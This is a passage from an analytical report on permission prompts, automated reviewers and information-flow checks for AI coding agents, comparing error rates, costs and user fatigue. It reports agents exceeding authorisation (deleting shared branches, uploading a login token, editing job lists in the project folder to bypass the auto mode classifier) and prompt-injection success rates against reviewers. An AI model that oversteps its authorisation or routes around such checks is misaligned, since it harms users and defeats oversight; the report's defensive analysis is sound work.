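Earlier studies found more mixed results than the experiment with Claude Code. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings that real users saw in May and June 2013. The table compares their results with those for phone permissions and Anthropic's planted commands.

| Prompt | Does it indicate a real danger? | If the user refuses | Result |
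|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and phishing warnings in browsers | Nearly always | The user doesn't visit the page | Users clicked through 9% to 23% |
| Certificate warnings in browsers | Often not | The user doesn't visit the page | Users clicked through 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome |
| Android permissions in 2011 | It lists what the app may do | The phone doesn't install the app | 17% of participants paid attention |
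| Planted commands in Claude Code | Yes, but most other prompts don't | The agent can't run the command | Testers approved 86.4% |

In the browser study, as in Anthropic's experiment, people paid less attention to warnings they saw often. The study also found signs that technically skilled users ignore warnings more, which fits the survey of developers. According to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*, the researchers recommended limiting the number of alerts.

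Certificate warnings in Firefox and Chrome show how much design may matter. In 2013, Firefox users needed three clicks to continue, and the browser then remembered the exception by default. Chrome users needed one click but saw the warning again on every visit, so Chrome's higher click-through rate may come partly from people repeating a decision they had already made. Akhawe and Felt also found that a fifth of the Firefox users who clicked through changed a default setting while doing so, so at least some of them were thinking about what they were doing.

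Malware warnings work under conditions that most agent prompts lack. They are rare and almost always correct, they fill the page, and the user loses little by going back. An agent's permission prompt usually concerns a safe action, appears many times a day, and delays the user's work. In these respects it is more like Chrome's certificate warning. It also differs from the phone permission screens of 2011, which made users accept an app's whole list or give up the app, whereas an agent's user can usually refuse one action and let the work continue.

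### Whether prompts can work at all

Willison predicted in 2023 that users of AI assistants would suffer from "dialog fatigue" and learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, so prompts would probably fail as a security measure. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, similarly warned that people facing thousands of requests would approve them by reflex. The argument runs as follows:

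1. A useful agent takes many actions that could do harm.
2. If it asks about each one, people stop reading the prompts.
3. A prompt that nobody reads gives no protection.
4. Prompts therefore can't protect users of agents.

The evidence supports the second step for frequent prompts that show raw commands, but the conclusion covers all prompts, including rare and informative ones. The browser data contradict that conclusion, since most people heeded malware and phishing warnings. The tests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also contradict it, because explaining an action's consequences more than halved approvals of unsafe requests.

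Participants refused more often, but they also became better at telling legitimate requests from illegitimate ones. Approvals of legitimate requests fell much less than approvals of illegitimate ones, so the gap between the two rates grew from 37 to 62 percentage points. If the prompt had only made people nervous, both rates would have fallen without the gap widening.

Few products give users this kind of help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, and some show no context at all. Previews of the exact changes contain much more information, but products generally offer them only for file edits. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect such previews when reviewing code were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. These developers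 may simply be more careful, but the preview also gives them something concrete to check.

A prompt can also describe what a command does to the user's files instead of showing the command itself. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does this. Suppose a build command runs a malicious script that tries to read the user's private login key. A conventional prompt shows the harmless-looking build command. YoloFS lets the command start, stops it when it tries to open the key, and asks the user about that file by name.

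YoloFS holds back all changes to files until the user has reviewed them, so the user doesn't have to approve each one in advance. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it and needed less input from the user. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent detected and reversed it, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Holding back changes moves some of the burden to a final review, which can also be too long to read properly. In the developer survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write.

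Prompts can therefore work when their content is better, but this doesn't show that they keep working as they accumulate. Clearer prompts may still lose their advantage after 50 repetitions, and longer explanations take longer to read. An information-flow check can improve both the number of prompts and their content, because it prompts the user less often and can show which untrusted source led to the request.

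### What an approval log should record

An organisation that relies on permission prompts needs to know whether its users are still reading them. In the developer survey, only 20% of respondents said they log or audit what their agents do. A useful log would record the following for every request:

- the exact text the user saw, including any file, recipient or account it named
- the type of action and the rule or label that triggered the prompt
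- the number of earlier prompts in the session and the time since the last one
- the notice time and the decision time, recorded separately
- whether the user opened a preview or asked for more information
- the answer, any changes the user made to the proposed action, and whether the decision came from the user, a saved rule or an automated reviewer
- whether the request was planted and, if not, whether anyone later reversed the action or reported a problem

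The log should also include actions that run without a prompt because of a saved rule or a bypass mode. Otherwise, the statistics will exclude users who turn off the prompts.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, would classify an agent as working without approval for each action, regardless of its settings, if such records show that reviewers accept its proposals reflexively. They suggest periodically inserting proposals that are wrong but harmless, intercepting them before they take effect, and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The share of planted proposals that reviewers catch should appear next to the share of safe proposals they refuse, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted one.

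Between these tests, response times can reveal problems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. A reviewer who stops asking for evidence when the stakes are high may also have stopped reviewing. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. The measures can also become unreliable once they are targets, because people penalized for quick approvals can wait ten seconds before clicking "allow".

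Planted requests are harder to game, but measuring a decline takes many of them. An organisation needs about 100 planted requests early in sessions and another 100 late to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 17% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level. The planted requests have to be rare, or they will make users unusually alert. If one in every 200 prompts is planted, the test takes 40,000 prompts. A team of 50 people who each see 100 prompts a day would finish in eight working days, but a single user would need more than a year.

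## Replacing prompts with an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of the user, has become the main alternative to permission prompts in coding agents. Anthropic's version is called auto mode, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan start in it from release 2.1.283. Like an information-flow check, a reviewer reduces prompts, but it judges whether an action fits the user's request instead of tracking where the data came from.

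### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the design:

1. Fixed rules fire first. Software allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and applies the user's own narrow permissions. It sets aside broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review.
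2. Software also allows edits to files inside the project folder, since the user can inspect and undo them later.
3. A classifier judges every remaining call, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage produces a single token, block or allow, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If the answer is "allow", the call runs.
4. If the answer is "block", a second stage reads the same input, reasons in writing and makes the final decision.
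5. After a tool has run, a separate probe screens the result for injected instructions. If it finds any, the program adds a warning before the agent reads the result.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

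The classifier applies more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or skipping a required review. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the tool results. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and it keeps injected text away from the classifier. But the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or invented it. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but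 it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

### Error rates and added time

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained synthetic attempts to send private data outside.

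| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then misclassified something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" is not consent to overwrite the project's history.

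The 17% corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for the classifier to detect as well.

The reviewer's main advantage is its low false-alarm rate. If one call in 200 is dangerous, about half of its blocks would be needless, compared with 94% of the prompts in the earlier example. After a needless block, the agent would usually retry without interrupting the user. False alarms alone would reach the limit of twenty blocks only after about 5,000 harmless calls.

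Anthropic gives no figure for the delay. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says only that there may be a small effect on tokens, cost and latency. The delay can be roughly estimated from the design. Each reviewed tool call needs one extra model call that writes a single token, and about one harmless tool call in twelve also needs the second stage. If that stage writes 200 tokens at 20 ms each, it adds 4 s to those calls, or an average of about 0.3 s across all harmless calls reviewed. Reading the input takes additional time, although the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's reading. The total should still be much less than the delay from the RTBAS model judge, which more than doubled the running time. Since August 2026, Anthropic has not charged subscribers on its main individual and team plans for the classifier's tokens.

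### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer that examines fewer actions. Codex runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer judges only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as a command that has to run outside the sandbox.

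*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would have produced 720 prompts, so the reviewer cut the number by a factor of 240. It also needed far fewer model calls than a reviewer that judges every shell command.

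The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves. On synthetic tests, it missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections in three attack categories. Its miss rate for injections rose to 9.8% when the tests included destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses minor. OpenAI invented its overeager cases, while Anthropic took its own from real sessions, so the 9.7% doesn't show that Auto-review is more accurate than auto mode.

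The Codex reviewer can run read-only checks, such as looking up who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it. It also receives tool results, so an attacker's text can reach it. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve a refused action for one retry, which the reviewer may still refuse.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence that auto mode is the better reviewer, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with no permission checks at all, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Without a reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review stopped about two-thirds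 of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test also does not show that auto mode is immune to injection. Willison (2026) reported in late August that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time.

### Evidence from everyday use

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had already flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

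Users chose their own mode, so this doesn't establish that auto mode prevented the harm. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each call by hand when working on production systems. If others do the same, sessions with manual approval offer more opportunities for serious harm. But auto mode sessions may run longer, giving the agent more time to do damage.

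The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so auto mode could have a lower rate of serious harm among those sessions but a higher rate overall. Suppose each mode has the same number of sessions, and monitoring flags 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode, perhaps because it also flags blocked attempts. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the monitoring flagged in each mode.

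Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at organisations that adopted it submit about 25% more pull requests. Some of this difference may arise because people who already relied heavily on agents switched first, or because those with well-tested code felt safer switching. Pull requests are also a poor measure of work, since an agent can split one change into several. Anthropic could measure auto mode's effect on both harm and finished work by turning it on for a random half of willing teams and counting both across all their sessions.

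Vorwerck reports that, in production, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which is plausible because the reviewer exists to remove interruptions. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, independently of one another, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

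### AmPermBench: requests with unclear limits

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on ambiguous requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or code branches. The requests differ in how specific they are, how many targets they could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For instance, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a similarly named job belongs to someone else.

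The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond the authorised targets, and auto mode let 115 of them through (81.0%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (19.8%).

File edits explain part of the result. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored objects in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the list instead, which had the same effect and skipped the classifier. The classifier judged 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the authorised ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of four tasks.

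These rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Together, the two tests show that a reviewer's error rate depends strongly on how difficult the requests are.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and with Qwen Code, another coding agent. They then added to each request a sentence stating its limits, such as deleting only files that belong to the user and to a particular project. The original rows below come from live runs. For the other rows, the reviewers judged the same recorded actions again.

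| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions allowed, original request | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Authorised actions blocked, original request | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Unauthorised actions allowed, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Authorised actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, and the agents behaved differently, so the columns can't be used to rank the reviewers. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 unauthorised actions and Codex's proposed 84. Decisions also varied between runs. When Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 actions again with the original requests, it allowed 16 of them instead of 13.

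Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. This suggests that the answer key does not follow mechanically from the wording of the requests, although Ji and colleagues describe it that way. The original scores therefore partly measure whether a reviewer can guess an unwritten rule. They still count against auto mode, because its own instructions treat the agent's choices as unauthorised by default, and a reviewer that followed them strictly would have blocked more of the unauthorised actions.

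Stronger models didn't solve the problem. When Codex's reviewer judged the 84 unauthorised actions again, it allowed 77, and a stronger OpenAI model allowed 82. Stating the limits helped far more, and it changed the agents' behaviour as well as the reviewers' decisions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating the limits from the answer key, while real users would have to think of the limits themselves and might leave some out.

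Written limits also don't help a reviewer that can't identify a command's target. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. Even with the limits stated, models missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations when they judged them without tool results, compared with 4% when they had the results. Auto mode's classifier doesn't see tool results, in order to keep injected text out.

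### Reviewer and information-flow check compared

| | Information-flow check | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | If labels and policies are right, untrusted text can't trigger a forbidden call, even if it fools the agent | None, but fewer harmful actions run |
| Attacks it misses | Indirect leaks, and data with the wrong label | Harmful actions that look like part of the task |
| The agent's own mistakes | Missed if all the data involved is trusted | Sometimes caught, especially destructive ones |
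| Labelling and policy work | Labels for data sources and a policy for each tool | None to start, but it works better with written limits |
| Added time | Under 1 ms to compare labels, more if models trace influence or read hidden text | At least one model call per reviewed action |
| Usual burden | Prompts or lost tasks | Retries and some remaining risk |

Two incidents from Anthropic's internal log show the difference. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. An information-flow check might well have allowed this, since all the data involved could have been trusted, but auto mode's rules target this kind of action. In the other, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. If the token had carried a confidentiality label, a fixed rule could have blocked the upload even if it looked reasonable to a model.

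In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on AgentDojo, with CaMeL representing information-flow control and Claude Sonnet 5 as the model in each system. They proposed calls that a task didn't need and recorded which ones each defence would allow, weighting each call by the harm it could do. They also measured how much each defence impeded ordinary work.

| | CaMeL | Auto mode |
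|---|---|---|
| Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | 9% | 30% |
| Attacks whose required calls it would allow | 16 of 609 | 74 of 581 |
| Legitimate calls refused, same 316 calls | 32% | 1–3% |
| Change in tasks completed, no attack | −21.6 points | −3.4 points |

CaMeL left less room for attacks than auto mode but prevented more legitimate work. Auto mode was only slightly stricter than a simple list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on their arguments, which would have allowed 36% of the unneeded calls.

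Auto mode might do better in normal use. Sharma and colleagues obtained its verdicts by instructing the agent to propose each call, and they gave the classifier no earlier calls as context. When they put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because it treated the message as authorisation. They didn't measure how much time or how many tokens either system used.

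### The arguments on each side

Anthropic argues that a reviewer that catches 83% of overeager actions is a large improvement for users who would otherwise bypass all permission checks, but concedes that it may be worse for those who read every prompt carefully. The experiment with planted commands suggests that few people read prompts that carefully.

Willison (2026) agrees that the reviewer is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands in that experiment. He would rather limit what the agent can reach. The remaining errors matter more against attackers than against accidents, because attackers can look for the cases that the reviewer gets wrong. Apollo Research attacked auto mode at Anthropic's request, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. At that rate, if 1,000 agents obeyed attacks like these, about 70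 of the attacks would still get through.

*APPA* adds that filters on individual calls don't combine into a guarantee about a whole run. An agent might read a secret in one step, rewrite it in another and upload the result in a third, and a reviewer could approve each step. Labels would follow the secret through all three steps.

The main reply is that this guarantee doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes, which Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch, or leaks through the agent's choice of actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and information flow, adds that such leaks can be efficient in systems where data can also act as instructions. The guarantee also requires someone to assign labels, while a reviewer works from the first day.

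That last advantage is smaller when mistakes would be serious. The AmPermBench results suggest that a reviewer needs written limits to be reliable, and someone has to write that policy. This is probably easier than writing a policy with labels, since a user can simply write "only my own files", but a model still has to interpret the sentence. None of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed combined low user effort, formal rules and enforcement without a model's judgement.

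### Using both

The safest combination lets the information-flow check decide and gives the reviewer only a veto. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under fixed permissions, lets a model block an action or pass it to the user, but not allow one that the rules forbid. This keeps the guarantee and catches some ordinary mistakes, but the user still has to answer the check's prompts.

The reviewer reduces those prompts by answering some of them in the user's place. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, 100 of them fail the check, and one of those 100 is an attack. If the reviewer judges only the 100, it uses 900 fewer model calls than a reviewer that judges everything, and the attack has the same chance of getting through. The user sees few or no prompts, but protection against that attack now depends on the reviewer's judgement, and nobody looks for mistakes in the other 900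 calls. A more cautious version would let the reviewer approve only actions that the user can undo, and would ask the user about payments and outgoing messages.

Labels could also improve the reviewer's decisions. Auto mode's classifier could receive a label marking a recipient's address as coming from an untrusted web page, without receiving the page itself, so the attacker's text would still not reach the classifier.

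Anthropic has already added some fixed facts and rules of this kind. Before Claude Code pushes code to a server, the classifier now receives the result of a check on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic has also instructed the classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, even if the user asks, but this instruction works only if the classifier recognises the secret. Users can set stricter limits with "deny" rules, which don't rely on the classifier and which Claude Code enforces in every mode. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving car company, use these rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, including those that delete whole folders, and leave the remaining decisions to auto mode.

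## What counts as an acceptable cost

Whichever design an organisation chooses, some delay, interruption, lost work or risk remains, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Researchers and developers apply four standards, often without saying which:

- The overhead is small compared with the agent's own running time.
- Users don't notice the delay, or don't mind it.
- The burden is smaller than the harm it prevents.
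- The burden is low enough that users keep the check switched on.

### Overhead compared with the agent's own work

People who build defences usually compare the overhead with something larger. Chinaei calls ARM's overhead "negligible" compared with the time model calls take. Shim and colleagues call FlowSeal's "modest" because a run on live accounts cost $0.052, compared with $0.042 for a rival defence. In their simulated tests, FlowSeal raised the cost per run by 18% and the number of model calls by 22% compared with an undefended agent.

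*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a defence in which a model judges a coding agent's critical requests to the operating system. The defence added 79% to the running time and 38% to the cost, which the paper calls "an expected effect" of using a model as the judge. The paper also notes that a similar defence, AgentSentinel, added 356% to the running time. Neither the explanation nor the comparison shows that AgentBouncer's overhead is acceptable.

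In their survey, Kim and colleagues say existing information-flow checks have "substantial runtime overhead", which makes them less practical for agents that must respond quickly. They are referring to methods that run the model several times or hide text in variables, not to the label comparison that Chinaei timed. Rule-based checking can also take longer than Chinaei's figure suggests. In Flowsh, Kim and colleagues found that most of the extra time in a shell call is spent monitoring which files the command reads and starting a new process to fetch their labels.

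Comparing a check's delay with the agent's running time doesn't show whether anyone minds the delay. AgentBouncer's extra 48 s on a 60 s task would annoy a developer who is watching, but wouldn't matter if the task ran overnight. The same comparison can't be used for the prompts a check shows the user, because an agent without a check may not show any.

### What users notice and tolerate

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that screens each customer's request to Uber's customer-facing agents and each answer. The model doesn't track information flow, but the customer has to wait for it. Uber required a response in under 100 ms, so it chose a model with a median response time of 95 ms over one with 150 ms.

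The slower model wrongly approved 7% of adversarial requests, compared with 15% for the faster one, but it blocked slightly more legitimate requests. With two checks per exchange, the slower model would add about 0.11 s. Pal and colleagues don't present evidence that customers would notice this delay on top of the time the agent takes.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarises three response-time limits that interface designers have long used. A response within 0.1 s feels immediate, one within 1 s preserves the user's train of thought, and after about 10 s attention drifts. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, quoted in UChicago WebDev's *Week 4* course notes, advises giving users an estimated finish time for longer waits because they will want to do other things.

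Nielsen's website, UX Tigers, presents such limits as permanent on the grounds that the human brain doesn't change. A literature review on Web Performance Calendar is more sceptical. Its author followed the citations behind the limits and found that two works, by Miller in 1968 and Nielsen in 1993, dominate them. The limits are best treated as rough guides.

Response-time limits apply to the whole wait, not just the part the check adds. Adding 4 s to an 8 s task takes it past the 10 s limit. Adding 4 s to a 76 s wait, the median in Pu and colleagues' study, probably makes little difference, because many users have already turned to something else.

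People may tolerate longer waits from language models than these limits suggest. Tan and colleagues had 240 people use a chat assistant for writing or advice tasks, and delayed the start of every answer by 2, 9 or 20 s. The share who noticed a delay was 27% at 2 s, 66% at 9 s and 82% at 20 s. The length of the delay had no significant effect on frustration, trust or the number of requests. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 45% said it made little or no difference, and 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive.

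Participants rated the answers as less thoughtful after a 2 s wait than after the longer waits, although the same model wrote them all. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor way to set a time limit, since a delay can make an answer seem better without improving it.

People tolerate less delay in spoken conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) tested delays of 1.5, 4 and 6.5 s with 54 people. Of these, 57% liked the fastest agent most and 61% liked the slowest least. Neither experiment involved an agent that makes a series of tool calls, so neither shows how much delay people will accept at each step of a longer task.

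### Harm prevented, and whether users keep the check on

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally, because following it takes effort worth far more than the direct losses it prevents. If a user answers ten prompts a day and each takes 12 s, the prompts take eight hours over 240 working days. They benefit the user only if they prevent losses worth more than a day's work.

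Herley's argument also explains why a check must be light enough that people keep it on. If users think prompts take more effort than they are worth, they turn the prompts off, as many Claude Code users do. A check that stops 90% of attacks but runs in only half of sessions stops 45% overall, while one that stops 60% and runs in 90% of sessions stops 54%. Anthropic's case for auto mode rests partly on this standard. But adoption alone can't show that a check is worthwhile, because users would have no reason to turn off a check that did nothing.

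DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a rule for weighing the cost of asking against harm in individual decisions. Asking a person costs c₁ in labour, and a wrong action costs c₂. The agent should ask when its probability of being wrong is greater than c₁/c₂. For example, if an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure.

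Their rule assumes that the person always decides correctly. If the person stops a wrong action with probability h, asking prevents an expected loss of p·h·c₂, so the agent should ask only when

p > c₁ / (h·c₂).

Users refused 13.6% of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. At that rate, the risk needed to justify a prompt is about seven times higher than it would be if users caught everything.

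An agent also can't be relied on to apply such a rule on its own. Without information about costs, some of the eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested usually acted when they were just over 54% likely to be right, while others usually asked even at 91%. The models chose better, but still not reliably, when they were told the costs and allowed to reason first. An information-flow check avoids this problem because it follows a fixed rule for when to ask.

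### Adding up the expected cost

The four kinds of burden can be combined into an expected cost per task:

E = a·ΔL + b·n·t + v·x + q·(1 − s)·H

The terms are the time spent waiting for the check, the effort of answering prompts, the tasks lost and the harm the check doesn't prevent. The values below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| ΔL | Minutes of waiting that the check adds, excluding time spent on prompts | 0.2 with a check, otherwise 0 |
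| a | Cost of a minute of waiting | $1 |
| n | Prompts per task | 8 if the agent always asks, 1 if it asks only when a check fails |
| t | Minutes of the user's time per prompt | 0.2 |
| b | Cost of a minute of the user's time | $1 |
| x | Share of tasks lost because of the check | 1% if it asks, 15% if it blocks |
| v | Loss from an unfinished task | $10 |
| q | Chance that a task includes a dangerous action | 1 in 1,000 |
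| s | Chance that the user or the check stops that action | 50% if the user decides, 100% if the check blocks |
| H | Harm if the action goes ahead | $2,000 |

The example assumes that every dangerous action fails the check and that users approve every safe one. It leaves out the provider's charge for extra model calls, which would be a fifth term. These are the costs per task:

| Design | Waiting | Prompts | Lost tasks | Remaining harm | Total |
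|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask, no check | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Always ask | $0 | $1.60 | $0 | $1.00 | $2.60 |
| Check, ask if it fails | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Check, block if it fails | $0.20 | $0 | $1.50 | $0 | $1.70 |

Asking the user every time halves the harm but takes more of their time than it saves. The check gives the same protection with an eighth as many prompts. Blocking costs slightly more than asking here, but it would cost less if more precise labels reduced the share of lost tasks from 15% to 12%.

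The burden of a prompt depends on more than how long it takes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores the burden of an agent's questions. Each question adds one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is unnecessary. When two conversations had the same number of questions, the score matched people's judgement of which took more effort in 75% of comparisons, excluding ties. A confusing prompt should therefore have a higher b than a clear one, even if both take 12 s.

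### When another prompt increases the harm

The example so far assumes that users catch half of the dangerous actions however many prompts they see. Suppose instead that users tire, as in Turan's simulation. A session contains ten tasks, and the chance of catching a dangerous action starts at 50% and falls by half a percentage point for each prompt in the session. With n now counting the prompts in a session,

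h(n) = 50% − 0.5n percentage points.

With the check, the user sees ten prompts per session and catches 45% of dangerous actions, so the total cost rises from $1.50 to $1.60 per task. With an agent that always asks, the user sees 80 prompts and catches only 10% of dangerous actions, so the total rises from $2.60 to $3.40, and $1.80 of the original $2.00 of harm remains.

An extra prompt gives the user a chance to catch one more action but reduces the chance of catching the others. Let p be the probability that the extra action is dangerous, and Q the probability that one of the actions already covered by prompts is. The extra prompt increases the expected harm if

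p·h(n + 1) < Q·[h(n) − h(n + 1)].

In the example, Q is 1% per session, and the eleventh prompt lowers the catch rate from 45% to 44.5%. This prompt therefore increases harm unless the extra action has at least a 1 in 8,900 chance of being dangerous. Including the 12 s of user time raises the risk needed to justify the prompt to about 1 in 3,000.

This result depends on the assumption that each prompt reduces the attention people give to the others. If h stayed constant, the right-hand side would be zero, so an extra prompt could waste time but never increase the harm. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits this assumption but doesn't prove it.

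How well the check picks out risky actions also matters. If it could not identify them and the danger were spread evenly over all 80 actions, asking the user about 50 would stop 15.6% of dangerous actions, compared with 5.6% for asking about ten and 10% for asking about all 80.

### Three settings

The best design depends on who is waiting and how much an error costs. The table applies the falling catch rate to three settings:

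- **At the screen:** the user waits for the agent, as in the example above.
- **Overnight:** waiting costs nothing unless a prompt holds up a task until morning, which costs $5. The check leads to prompts in 20% of tasks, while an agent that always asks holds up all of them.
- **Payments or production systems:** the user is at the screen, but a dangerous action causes $200,000 of harm instead of $2,000.

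| Design | At the screen | Overnight | Payments or production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask, no check | $2.00 | $2.00 | $200.00 |
| Always ask | $3.40 | $8.40 | $181.60 |
| Check, ask if it fails | **$1.60** | $2.40 | $110.50 |
| Check, block if it fails | $1.70 | **$1.50** | **$1.70** |

Asking the user is slightly better than blocking when the user is at the screen and can answer at once, but blocking is better overnight because the agent can move on to other work instead of waiting for an answer.

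Slower checks also make more sense overnight. Suppose two extra minutes of model calls per task made labels more precise and cut the share of blocked tasks from 15% to 8%. This would save $0.70 per task but cost $2.00 in waiting time if someone were at the screen. Overnight, nobody is waiting, so the organisation would pay only the provider's charge. *PowerLens* (2026), which describes an agent that manages a phone's battery, uses similar reasoning to call a 12.2 s decision time "acceptable", since the agent's decisions come minutes apart. In *The Patience Paradox*, an opinion piece without data, akirk likewise expects people to become more patient as agents do more unsupervised.

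For payments, the remaining harm is so large that waiting time and prompts hardly affect the total. Even losing every task, at $10 each, would cost less than relying on a user who catches 45% of dangerous actions. Blocking has almost no cost in the table because the example assumes it leaves no harm. In practice, someone will probably process the blocked payment by hand and could fall for the same forged invoice. The organisation therefore needs a separate way to verify the details, such as calling the supplier on a known number.

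### Why reversible actions need fewer prompts

If the user can undo an action, a mistake usually costs less. Let g be the chance that someone notices the mistake in time and can reverse it, and U the cost of doing so. The expected harm from a dangerous action that goes ahead is then

g·U + (1 − g)·H.

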